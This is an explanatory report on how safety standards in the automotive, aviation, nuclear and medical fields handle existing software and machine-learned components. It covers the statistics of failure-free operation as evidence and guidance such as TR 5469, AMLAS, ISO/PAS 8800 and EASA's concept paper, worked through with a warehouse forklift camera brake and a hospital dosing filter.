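Car makers work to ISO 26262, which assigns hazards an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that the level depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved could control it. Clause 12 of Part 8 lets a developer "qualify" an existing software component by specifying its requirements, interfaces, known faults and behaviour under abnormal conditions, then testing it against that specification for the intended use. At ASIL D, the developer must also measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Clause 14 of the same part allows a separate proven-in-use argument.

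Admitting existing software without full development records works best for a small component with a clear job. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) pointed out that developers of automated vehicles often rely on open-source tools and libraries that were not developed to ISO 26262. In January 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8926, a specification that covers such software but has a lower status than a full standard. According to the Standards Council of Canada's *ISO/PAS 8926:2024*, it helps developers determine what matters about the software and its use in the vehicle, including whether the software needs external mechanisms to detect and control its failures.

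Aviation makes the fewest concessions to existing software. DO-178C, the software standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011, requires commercial software in an aircraft to satisfy the same objectives as any other software. If the supplier's records are inadequate, the applicant for certification has to fill the gaps. The standard sets 71 objectives at level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, 26 at level D, where the effect would be minor, and none at level E, where a failure would not affect safety.

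When a manufacturer moves software to a different aircraft, a new safety assessment determines the assurance level the software must meet. If the old records do not support that level, engineers may reconstruct missing documents by working backwards from the code. They may also propose service history as alternative evidence. They must then show the certification authority that the earlier operating environment was relevant, that people reported problems reliably and that the software stayed under version control.

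The American nuclear industry uses a procedure called commercial-grade dedication. It lets a plant use an ordinary industrial part in a safety role after a "dedicating entity", which can be the plant itself, has established reasonable assurance that the part will perform its safety function. The entity first identifies the part's critical characteristics, meaning those the part needs to perform that function. It then verifies them by one or more of four methods: tests and inspections, a survey of the supplier's quality controls, inspection during manufacture, and a review of past performance.

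In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put conditions on the last method. A buyer could rely on past performance alone only if industry-wide data applied directly to the intended safety use and an audit had confirmed that the manufacturer controlled changes to the product. For digital equipment, industry guidance from 1996 added "dependability" characteristics that cannot be checked by inspecting the finished part, such as the quality of the software's development. It called for more scrutiny of equipment that is more complex or more important to safety. Since 2022 the NRC has also accepted SIL certification under IEC 61508 to support the dependability part of the dedication.

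### A trained model as SOUP

Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues (2021), in *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems*, argue that a third-party trained model already qualifies as SOUP, whether the manufacturer builds it into the program, calls it as an online service or loads it as data. They propose keeping the existing duties and asking the model's supplier to document the input data, the algorithm's design and the decisions based on its output. The paper is a short proposal and includes no trial on a real device.

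Much of the SOUP procedure carries over. The filter's vendor can record which language model it uses, specify the hardware, test the assembled product and plan for the model being wrong. Controlling the version takes more care if the model is an online service, because the supplier can change or withdraw it. The vendor would need a contract that fixes the version and requires the supplier to give notice of any change.

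Specifying the model is much harder. The Johner Institute points out that a manufacturer only has to specify the functions it uses, so nobody has to write a complete specification of an operating system. That works for a function like "save this file", which has a clear correct result. But the filter uses a model because nobody can write a complete rule for recognising dangerous dosing advice in whatever words it appears.

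The vendor can still specify part of the job, such as the dose limits for a list of medicines and a maximum miss rate on a defined set of questions. Good results would be evidence of how the software handles questions of that kind. They would be weaker evidence for unusual questions, because models can behave unpredictably on inputs far from their training data, as *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) notes.

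Completing the SOUP tests does not necessarily show whether the model is any good. In an article for the Johner Institute on machine-learning libraries, Haase and a co-author say that verifying the library means checking that it calculates the output the trained model mathematically implies. A model with 30 inputs that can each take seven values has about 2.3 × 10²⁵ possible input combinations, so the check can cover only a sample of them. The article states that the test does not show whether the model's answers are true, which is a matter for validation of the device. A vision model that fails to detect kneeling workers would pass, provided the library calculated the model's output correctly.

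The duty to review known faults raises a different difficulty. A conventional supplier can report that version 2.3 crashes when a file name is empty, and the manufacturer can avoid empty file names. A model's supplier is more likely to publish benchmark scores and general warnings. A statement such as "misses 2% of people in poor light" is useful because the warehouse could improve its lighting, but it does not identify which people the model will miss. The vendor can build its own list of failures through testing, but that list will be incomplete, and retraining may remove some failures while introducing others.

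The IEC 61508 routes are harder still. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI at all, which would rule out these routes regardless of the evidence. Even on a more generous reading, the camera would fail the 2016 proven-in-use rules, because its exact input images practically never recur and nobody could document every combination. It would be hard to show that the language model meets the Route 3S rule on unneeded functions, because it can write poems and translate recipes, and the filter's vendor cannot remove those abilities or show that they never affect a dosing decision.

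Treating a model as SOUP is therefore worth doing because it gives control over versions, changes and the consequences of failure. It does little to show that the model works, so the vendor has to test the model in its intended use to get that evidence.

A third-party trained model would meet its main obstacle at a different point under each set of rules:

| Rules | What can replace missing records | How the demands grow | Main obstacle for a trained model |
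|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 (SOUP) | Requirements for the functions used, tests, fault review, risk control | Mostly between class A and class B | No complete specification or useful fault list |
| IEC 61508, Route 2S | Documented past use under the same conditions | Stricter failure targets; SIL 1 and 2 only under the 2016 rules | Inputs that never repeat exactly |
| IEC 61508, Route 3S | Specification, design description, tests and code review done afterwards | Rigour rises with the SIL | Unneeded abilities that nobody can remove |
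| ISO 26262 Part 8 and ISO/PAS 8926 | Qualification tests, past use, external safety mechanisms | Rises with the ASIL; code coverage at ASIL D | Code coverage says little about learned behaviour |
| DO-178C | Reconstructed documents or relevant service history | From no objectives at level E to 71 at level A | No requirements from which to trace the model's parameters |
| US commercial-grade dedication | Tests, supplier surveys, inspections, performance record | With safety significance and complexity | Critical characteristics that are hard to define and verify |

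## How much failure-free use can replace validation

A record of failure-free use is attractive evidence for a trained model because people can collect it without understanding the model's parameters. If a camera brake has stopped for every person who crossed its path in a year, that should count as some evidence that it works. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of crossings and on how well the record matches future use. A warehouse's record can realistically support a claim such as "misses fewer than 1% of people", but no feasible record comes close to supporting the strongest claims in safety engineering.

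### The basic calculation

Suppose the camera misses a person with probability p at each crossing, and the crossings are independent. The chance of n crossings without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is very small for a camera with a 1% miss rate, and the real camera gets through all n crossings, a miss rate of 1% or more becomes hard to believe. For 95% confidence, the chance must be at most 5%. Writing α for that 5% and taking logarithms gives:

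n ≥ ln(α) ÷ ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, the tester needs 29 crossings without a miss to support a miss rate of at most 0.1, 299 for 0.01 and 2,995 for 0.001. The number needed is roughly 3 ÷ p, where p is the maximum miss rate, because ln(0.05) is close to −3. The 95% means that a camera with a miss rate of exactly 1% would pass the 299-crossing test about one time in 20. It does not mean that a camera that passes has a 95% chance of having a miss rate of 1% or less, because that chance also depends on how likely such a rate was before the test.

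A test that permits one miss needs more crossings. The tester adds the chance of exactly one miss, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the chance of none, and the total must still be at most 5%. For a miss rate of 0.1, this raises the requirement from 29 crossings to 46. The tester has to choose the number of crossings and permitted misses in advance, because extending a test after it fails gives a bad camera extra chances to pass.

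For a component that works continuously, the equivalent measure is its failure rate per hour, λ. The chance of running T hours without failure is e^(−λT), so it takes about 3 ÷ λ failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years of continuous running on one machine, or 342 years on a thousand machines.

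Annex D of IEC 61508-7 offers "initial guidelines" for applying this mathematics to existing software with an operating history. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, considered the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. They calculated the failure-free history that would support the weakest failure figure each safety integrity level (SIL) allows:

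| Level | Demands, 95% confidence | Demands, 99% confidence | Hours, 95% confidence | Hours, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 46 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 460 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million | 460 million |

*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) quotes a recommendation of one million operating hours and at least two years' experience for SIL 3 and 4, together with safety analysis and detailed records of changes. A million hours without failure supports a rate of only about 3 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour at 95% confidence, which is in the SIL 1 band. A SIL 3 claim for a continuously used function would therefore also need substantial support from the other evidence.

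Supporting a SIL 1 claim for the forklift's brake would take 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or a year's use of 75 trucks at 4,000 hours each. Counting crossings instead of hours is quicker. In the earlier example, people cross a truck's path 50 times a year and the driver fails to react one time in ten. The brake then meets the SIL 1 limit if it misses at most 0.8% of people, and 373 crossings without a miss would support that figure. Ten trucks would record that many crossings in about nine months.

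The saving comes from including crossings where the driver stopped in time, so it assumes that the camera performs equally well when the driver does not react. That may be false, because dim light that hides a worker from the driver may also hide the worker from the camera.

### Why the strongest claims are out of reach

The mathematics of very low failure rates became pressing when aircraft makers gave software critical roles, because aviation authorities wanted catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) worked out that an observer with no prior opinion who sees software run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. Such an observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving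 even odds on a billion more. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds on a million must more or less believe before testing that the software will run that long without failure.

A developer's good reputation does not make up for the missing evidence. If a development method has succeeded on all n past projects, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the probability of success next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes in a row give about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini think this calculation probably overestimates the chance of success, because it treats each new project as similar to the old ones.

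In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first one. Butler and Finelli also tried to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs. When they fitted such a model to six experimental programs, it predicted that one program would need 23 bugs removed and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early and each remaining one takes longer to find.

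These results concern extreme targets, so they don't rule out a claim that a camera misses fewer than 1% of people. Butler and Finelli also identified an exception for extreme targets. Testing takes less time if a system rarely receives inputs in service but testers can run them quickly. With one input a day in service and ten a second in testing, their figure of 1.14 million years falls to 1.3 years.

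The dosing filter partly fits this exception, since a hospital can run thousands of stored draft answers through it in an afternoon. As Butler and Finelli point out, someone must still judge whether each result was right. The larger obstacle is that only dangerous drafts can test whether the filter misses any. If one draft in 1,000 is dangerous, the hospital would need about three million real drafts to find 2,995 dangerous ones. Pharmacists could write dangerous drafts themselves, but the formula's result would then apply only to drafts like theirs, which may be easier to catch than the assistant's own mistakes.

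### Adding what people already know

The basic calculation leaves out everything known about the camera before the first crossing. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible miss rate, and revises those probabilities as results come in. Few people can justify a complete prior, and a mathematically convenient one can contain assumptions that nobody would defend.

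Conservative Bayesian inference requires less from the assessor, who states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The result is the least favourable conclusion given by any prior consistent with those beliefs.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the camera misses at most one person in 10,000, and wants 95% confidence that it misses at most one in 100. In the worst case, a good camera misses exactly one in 10,000, and the remaining 10% of probability falls on miss rates just above one in 100, because bad cameras with those rates are the most likely to pass a test. The odds that the camera is good start at 9 to 1 and need to reach 19 to 1. Each crossing without a miss raises them by about 1%, so the assessor needs 76 such crossings instead of 299.

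Most of that saving depends on the prior. An assessor with only 50% confidence in the one-in-10,000 figure would need 296 crossings, almost as many as someone using the basic formula. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows the same pattern for self-driving cars. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death to show that a car matches the average American driver's fatality rate. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is about 100 times safer than that needs 69 million.

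The assessor would normally justify the prior with development records, test results and experience of similar systems, but an unvalidated component lacks some of that evidence.

In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) make a related calculation of the risk that a system fails on its next demand. In their example, assessors are 99% confident that the system fails at most once in a billion demands. If they are wrong, it fails at most once in 1,000. The worst-case average risk is 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of this risk comes from the 1% doubt, so showing an even lower failure rate with the same confidence would barely reduce the risk in early use.

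Failure-free use reduces that risk slowly. Bishop and his co-authors find that an assessor who starts with 80% confidence that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵ needs 1,000 failure-free demands to bring the worst-case risk of failure on the next demand down to 10⁻⁴. A system that failed every tenth time would not have survived 1,000 demands, and one that failed once in 100,000 would pose little risk. The worst case is a system that fails about once in 1,000 demands, because it still has a better than one-in-three chance of getting through 1,000 without a failure.

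### Letting safe use extend itself

Before first use, a company can show, for example, that five trucks are likely to run for two months without an accident, rather than prove that they will be safe for their whole lifetime. If they have no accidents, their record supports a longer period or a larger fleet. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this "bootstrapping" for aircraft. Flight tests need to justify only the first six months of a small fleet, whose experience then helps to justify the next six.

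Bishop and colleagues turned the idea into a calculation in 2022. The assessor starts with a probability that the system has no dangerous design fault at all, and makes the worst-case assumption about everything else. After a period of clean use, the calculation gives a "confidence horizon", the amount of future use that the system will probably complete without a mishap. For a horizon with 95% confidence:

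- a 92% prior probability of no dangerous fault supports about five times as much future use as past use;
- 82% supports as much future use as past use;
- 50% supports only a fifth as much.

With the 92% prior and a fixed fleet, two months without failures support ten more months of operation. A growing fleet reaches the end of this horizon sooner. In one example, five vehicles run for 24 months, and then ten more join every month. The horizon falls to 10 months before it starts to grow again. If only three vehicles join each month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

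The argument holds only if the system and its use stay the same, past demands represent future ones, and there have been no mishaps. A single mishap removes all the confidence, a result Bishop and colleagues consider reasonable in early use. The first period has no earlier operating record, so the people near those first trucks depend entirely on the prior being right.

The forklift resembles the case that suits bootstrapping best, in which a few vehicles do well-understood work in a protected place such as a factory or mine. But Bishop and colleagues have in mind a very simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes when a laser sensor detects a fixed obstacle ahead. Somebody might plausibly believe that such a monitor has no dangerous faults. Recognising people in camera images is much harder, and researchers keep finding errors in even the best pedestrian detectors.

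An assessor can replace "never fails" with "fails very rarely", but only over periods short enough that the added risk is negligible. If the camera misses at most one person in 10,000, the chance of a miss over 100 crossings is at most about 1%. Six trucks would reach 100 crossings in four months. To cover a much longer period, the assessor would need stronger evidence from tests or analysis, so bootstrapping can justify a short trial of the camera more easily than years of service.

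### The forklift's record

The formulas assume independent demands, and the easiest way to violate this assumption is to count each video frame as a demand. At 30 frames a second, 299 frames cover about ten seconds and may show only one person. Counting each crossing as a demand is better, but 299 crossings by the same ten workers, in the same vests and under the same lamps, still provide less evidence than 299 independent crossings would.

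*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* includes a calculation for an assessor who doubts that demands are independent. As the failure-free record grows, the assessor's worst-case confidence first rises and then falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures may mean only that conditions stayed easy. The warehouse can reduce this problem by staging crossings with different aisles, lighting and clothing, in roughly the proportions it expects in normal work.

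It is harder to rely on a failure-free record when software moves to another site. The 2016 proven-in-use rules require the same mix of inputs in both uses, and Ladkin and Littlewood give an example of why a similar mix is not enough. Some software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. If that combination never occurred in the old use but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will fail despite its failure-free record. They also describe software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

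A camera cannot meet that standard, but *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) offers a way to give old evidence partial credit if there is reason to think the new setting is no harder than the old one. In its numerical example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of driving in the first setting and 9% in the second. With 200 clean scenarios in the second setting, the assessor's confidence is 84.4% without earlier evidence and about 89.9% with 1,000 clean scenarios from the first setting. More old evidence would add very little. The camera vendor's outdoor records do not qualify, because the dim warehouse is probably harder than the outdoor setting.

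Unrecorded misses can make the calculation wrong. Ladkin and Littlewood require that every failure be detected, but if the camera misses a worker and the driver brakes anyway, the driver may not notice that the camera did nothing. If people record only half of the misses, a log with 299 crossings and no recorded miss supports an upper bound of about 2% on the miss rate, not 1%. If they record one miss in ten, the bound rises to about 10%. The warehouse therefore needs a separate way to find misses, such as a second sensor or people who review the video.

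Unnecessary braking is also hard to count, because when the truck stops and nobody is hurt, that doesn't show whether the stop was needed. A reviewer has to use the recorded images and speeds to work out what would have happened if the truck had kept moving.

### Logs that omit the kind of failure

A log may also record that the camera failed without recording how. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity*, by Salako and Muhammad, examines how this missing detail affects a reliability claim. They studied a monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, and proved four theorems about the worst-case confidence an assessor can have in the monitor's total failure rate. Two of the theorems apply when the log labels each failure by type, and two when it does not. Their examples use illustrative numbers, not data from real vehicles.

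Until a failure occurs, every assessor needs the same amount of clean use to reach 95% confidence, regardless of the labels. After one failure, the amounts they need differ greatly. In one example, the monitor fails after about 9 × 10¹¹ decisions. An assessor who takes the failure's type into account then needs about 10¹³ further clean decisions to return to 95% confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as one who ignores the type.

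Under weaker prior beliefs, the assessor who knows the type of failure can never get back to 95%. For example, the failure might be a missed person. Unless the evidence rules it out, a sceptic may suppose that any good monitor fails almost entirely through false alarms. The missed person is then strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one, and no later run of successes can overcome this objection. An assessor who sees only "one failure" in the log has no reason to raise the objection.

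A method designed to be cautious can therefore produce an overconfident answer from incomplete data. When logs don't label the type of each failure, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the result for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest. For the warehouse, it is easier to record at each failure whether the camera missed a person or braked for a shadow.

### When the vendor updates the model

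If the vendor retrains the model, the old record describes a different detector. Salako and Muhammad say their results hold only between significant updates, which include further training and a changed decision threshold. Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993 that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the software. They saw no way to become highly confident in the repaired version except to run it for a long time without a failure.

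Frequent updates can therefore prevent a record from becoming useful. Six trucks with 50 crossings each a year produce 25 crossings a month. If the vendor replaces the model monthly and the count restarts each time, the warehouse can never show that the miss rate is below about 11%. With a fixed model, the same trucks would reach 299 crossings in a year.

The count does not have to restart if the vendor can show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Bishop and colleagues note that the old record could then only understate the new version's safety. The vendor could run both versions on every stored crossing and look for people whom the old model detected and the new one misses. Finding none would be useful evidence, but only about the stored crossings, and a retrained model may fail on people who never appeared in them. The safer course for the warehouse is to accept fewer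 updates and keep a separate count for each version, so that an assessor can later decide how much of the older record still applies.

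## What standards ask of machine-learned safety components

A failure-free record takes months to build and covers one version of a model in one setting. Developers also need evidence from the data, training and tests that they can produce before first use. Standards bodies and the European aviation regulator are working out what that evidence should be, but so far they have published mostly guidance and drafts.

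### Where ordinary software evidence falls short

Conventional software assurance relies on engineers being able to read each other's designs and trace each piece of code to a requirement. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, machine learning prevents this because training produces the low-level design, which nobody can trace directly to what the function has to do.

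The most general guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469. It describes risks and methods but imposes no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

Besides the missing specification, it covers the difficulty that developers cannot separate one protective measure from another. In ordinary code, an engineer can add a check for one hazard and test that check alone. If the camera vendor adds pictures of kneeling workers to the training data, retraining can change how the model responds to everyone, including workers it used to detect, so the vendor has to test everything again.

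Code coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run, is also of little use for assessing a trained model. IEC 61508 lists several coverage measures, including the share of statements and branches that the tests execute. A typical neural network performs the same arithmetic on every image and has few branches, so testing it on a single picture of an empty aisle could execute nearly all of its code. TR 5469 still describes these measures as useful for the software libraries that run the model.

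A machine-learned model's behaviour depends on its training data. It cannot learn about situations that the data omit, and it may learn imperfectly about those they include. If the labels are wrong, it learns wrong answers. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can also change the output. Attackers usually design such changes, but sensor noise or a hardware fault may sometimes have a similar effect.

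A model can become less safe even if its parameters stay fixed. In "data drift", the inputs stop resembling the training data, for example because the warehouse replaces its lamps. In "concept drift", the correct response to the same input changes. For example, if the warehouse raises the speed limit for its trucks, a distance from a person that used to be safe may now be too short.

### Usage levels and technology classes

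TR 5469 offers an example of a scheme for deciding how to treat an AI component. One part of the scheme is the usage level, which describes the component's role. The forklift examples in this table are invented:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Forklift example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make automated decisions | A model that triggers the brake |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but makes no automated decisions | A model that reports a dirty lens to a technician |
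| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that generates the braking code |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions by the function | A tool that helps engineers design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A route planner that changes how often trucks meet people |
| D | Unable to affect the safety function, because of separation | A stock counter on an isolated computer |

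The other part is the technology class. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review fully under existing safety standards, such as a simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer sets by hand. Class II covers AI for which existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. Class III covers AI for which developers cannot identify such methods.

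At levels A1 to C, developers can use Class I technology under the existing standards and Class II technology with an "appropriate set of requirements", which they have to assemble themselves from those standards and the methods the report describes. The report, published in January 2024, says that no adequate methods were known for Class III at those levels. Developers can use all three classes at level D, the only level at which the model may keep learning after deployment.

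The boundary between Class II and Class III matters most for a trained model. To place a component in Class II, a developer has to judge that the available methods reduce the risk enough, which the safety case is also supposed to show. The label "Class II" therefore shouldn't count as evidence that a component is safe.

### Classifying the camera brake and the dosing filter

TR 5469 includes a worked example similar to the camera brake. A driverless platform carries materials around a warehouse, and its cameras feed a neural network that estimates the distance to everything in view. Ordinary software turns these estimates into a three-dimensional scene and stops the platform if something is too close. TR 5469 puts the network at usage level A1 and in Class II.

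The hypothetical forklift's model also belongs at A1 if the warehouse relies on it to reduce the risk to a tolerable level. Its class is less certain, because it has to recognise people. A tester can measure the correct value for a distance estimate, but needs a rule to decide whether a worker half hidden by a pallet counts as visible. Class II is still a reasonable starting point, since the report also puts a car's camera network there, in an example where one open question is how to specify what a pedestrian looks like.

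The vendor might prefer level C, which includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The forklift's driver and ordinary brakes may already make the risk acceptable without the camera, but sudden braking that throws the load could still be a critical failure. The vendor would have to address that hazard before claiming level C, and would still need an appropriate set of requirements for a Class II model.

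The dosing filter is at A1 if it blocks answers by itself, but A2 fits better if it only highlights a dose for a pharmacist to check. Its parts belong in different classes. The ordinary code that compares a dose with a table of limits is Class I. The model that extracts the medicine and dose from a sentence could be Class II, because pharmacists can mark each extraction right or wrong.

A general language model that judges whether any answer is dangerous is harder to classify. The methods for Class II depend heavily on examining the training data, and the hospital's vendor usually cannot see a commercial model's training data. Extensive testing can partly make up for this, but the gap on unfamiliar phrasing remains, so the cautious classification is Class III.

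### Linking the data to the hazards

For Class II models, TR 5469 recommends designing the training and test data around the hazard analysis. The developer has to answer four questions:

- Do the data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis?
- For each risk, do the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it?
- Are there enough examples of each situation, and do they differ enough from one another?
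- Do the results stay the same when an input varies in ways that should not matter?

The second question can involve many combinations. Suppose the camera vendor describes each crossing using four postures, four types of aisle, three kinds of clothing, three light levels and three degrees of concealment, which makes 432 combinations. One technique in the report is pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values appears together at least once, and 16 well-chosen scenes would achieve it here. Those 16 could still omit a kneeling worker in dark clothing behind a pallet. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 48 scenes, and the report suggests stricter coverage where the risk is more serious.

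Such coverage shows only that the vendor tried each combination. The vendor also needs many examples of each scene to estimate how often the model fails, and must keep test images separate from training images. Simulation can supply scenes that are too dangerous to stage, but the vendor must then show that the simulated images resemble what the camera would see.

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, now in preparation, will succeed the report. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements as well as advice. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance on using AI within safety functions, protecting AI systems with conventional safety functions, and using AI to develop safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain examples. Its voting and comment period as a committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, and it does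 not appear to have reached a later stage since.

### Turning a system target into a model requirement

A safety target applies to the whole forklift, while the vendor trains and tests a model, so someone has to convert the target into a requirement for the model. Under the SIL 1 limit, the forklift's brake may fail to activate for at most 0.8% of people.

The model cannot use the whole allowance, because the camera, computer and brake can fail too. If the vendor reserves a quarter of the allowance for those parts, the model can miss at most 0.6% of crossings. The vendor would need 498 representative crossings without a miss to support that figure with 95% confidence, by the formula for failure-free tests.

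The model examines images, however, and a crossing contains many of them. Suppose a person comes into view six metres ahead of a truck moving at two metres a second, and the truck needs three metres to stop. The model then has 1.5 seconds, or 15 images at ten a second, in which to detect the person. If one detection is enough and the errors are independent, the brake fails only when the model misses all 15 times. With a miss rate of q per image:

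q¹⁵ ≤ 0.006, so q ≤ 0.71

If errors in different images were independent, a model that misses the worker in 71% of images would be good enough. But a model that does not recognise kneeling workers will probably miss the same worker in all 15 images, so extra images barely help. If the errors always occur together, the limit per image is 0.6%. The limit for a real model lies somewhere between 0.6% and 71%, and nobody can work out where from a per-image score, so the vendor should write the requirement per crossing and test it with whole sequences.

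A low average miss rate can also hide a dangerous weakness. If one person in 20 is kneeling, a model that misses 10% of kneeling workers and 0.1% of everyone else has an overall miss rate of just under 0.6%. The model meets the requirement but is still a poor safeguard for anyone working near the floor. The hazard analysis should therefore set separate limits for such groups.

Unnecessary braking needs a limit too. If any single detection triggers the brake, a limit of one false stop in an 80-hour working week allows about one false detection per 2.9 million images. The vendor can reduce false stops by requiring several detections in a row, but this uses up some of the 1.5 seconds and makes misses more likely. The two limits have to come from the same hazard analysis, because a change that helps meet one can violate the other.

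Suppose the assistant drafts 100,000 answers a year, 100 of them dangerous, and the hospital accepts that one dangerous answer a year may get past the dosing filter. The filter may then miss at most 1% of dangerous drafts. If an update to the assistant doubles the number of dangerous drafts, the limit falls to 0.5%, even though the filter hasn't changed. The hospital therefore has to keep measuring how many dangerous drafts the assistant produces, as well as how many the filter misses.

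### Building the argument with AMLAS

A developer still needs to combine these requirements and results into a safety case. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is probably the most complete public method for doing so. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson, Picardi and colleagues, University of York, 2021) describes its six stages, each of which includes a template for part of the argument.

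1. **Scoping.** The developer describes the system, its environment and the model's role, and decides which of the system's safety requirements the model has to meet. The camera vendor would start with "the truck stops before it reaches a person" and separate the model's share from the brake's.
2. **Safety requirements.** The developer turns that share into requirements for performance, such as the 0.6% limit, and for robustness, such as the range of light levels in which the limit applies. Someone then has to check that a model meeting these requirements would actually make the truck safe enough.
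3. **Data.** The developer specifies what makes the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The data then go into separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Training.** The developer trains the model, tests it internally, and records why they chose that type of model and those settings.
5. **Verification.** Testers check the model against its safety requirements with data that the developers have not used. They may also use mathematical proof for properties that allow it.
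6. **Deployment.** The developer integrates the model into the system, tests the whole in realistic scenarios, and plans for wrong outputs and for conditions that depart from the original assumptions.

A developer who finds a problem at one stage goes back to an earlier one. If the camera misses kneeling workers during verification, the training data may include too few pictures of them, or the requirements may not mention them.

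The method shows an assessor where to look for each weakness. It does not set a passing score, so two developers could both follow it and accept very different miss rates. It also assumes that a good hazard analysis already exists. For the dosing filter, the vendor largely cannot carry out the data and training stages, because the language model's supplier has already completed them and may not share the records. The vendor could apply both stages properly to a smaller model that it trains itself.

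### Road vehicles

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is a specification for car makers. It does not cover a warehouse forklift, but its approach would suit one. It deals with two causes of harm. The first is a malfunction of the AI system, for example because of a fault in the software that runs the model. For this, the specification extends the car standard ISO 26262. The second is what the industry calls a functional insufficiency, where the system runs as built but is not good enough, for example because a camera model has never learned to recognise kneeling workers. For this, it extends another car standard, ISO 21448.

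The standard's main requirement is a project-specific assurance argument for the AI system. The developer derives safety requirements for the AI system, analyses how it could fail, and tests both the component and the finished system. The dataset has its own life cycle, which runs from safety analysis through design and verification to maintenance. After release, the developer collects field data, periodically re-evaluates the argument, and treats retraining as a change that needs new validation and approval.

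ISO explains that it cannot set detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many uses and the technology changes so quickly. This is a fair reason, but without detailed requirements, much of the burden falls on whoever evaluates the argument. An assessor can more easily check that a dataset analysis exists than judge whether it is good enough.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed guidance from a regulator. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, sets out objectives that applicants can use to prepare for approval, although they are not yet binding.

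The main new idea is learning assurance, which covers the planned actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements and perform well enough on data it was not trained on and under disturbances. Ordinary aviation assurance still applies to the rest of the system.

EASA also requires a precise description of the conditions in which the component will work. The operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system, and the operational design domain refines them for the part that contains the model. For the forklift, the first might be "indoor aisles at up to two metres a second". The second would add ranges for light level, camera height, distance and posture, and state where one range depends on another, such as a shorter detection distance in dim light. Developers use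 this description to select data and to monitor inputs in service.

The concept paper sorts AI by the division of authority between the system and the person:

- At Level 1, the AI supports a person who takes every decision and carries out every action.
- At Level 2, the AI can select and carry out actions, but the person keeps full oversight and can override it at any time.
- At Level 3, the AI has full authority, with remote monitoring or no human involvement.

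If these levels applied to forklifts, a camera that only sounds a buzzer would be Level 1. A camera that gently slows the truck and lets the driver cancel would be Level 2. An emergency brake is harder to classify because, even if the driver is allowed to override it, it may finish acting before they can.

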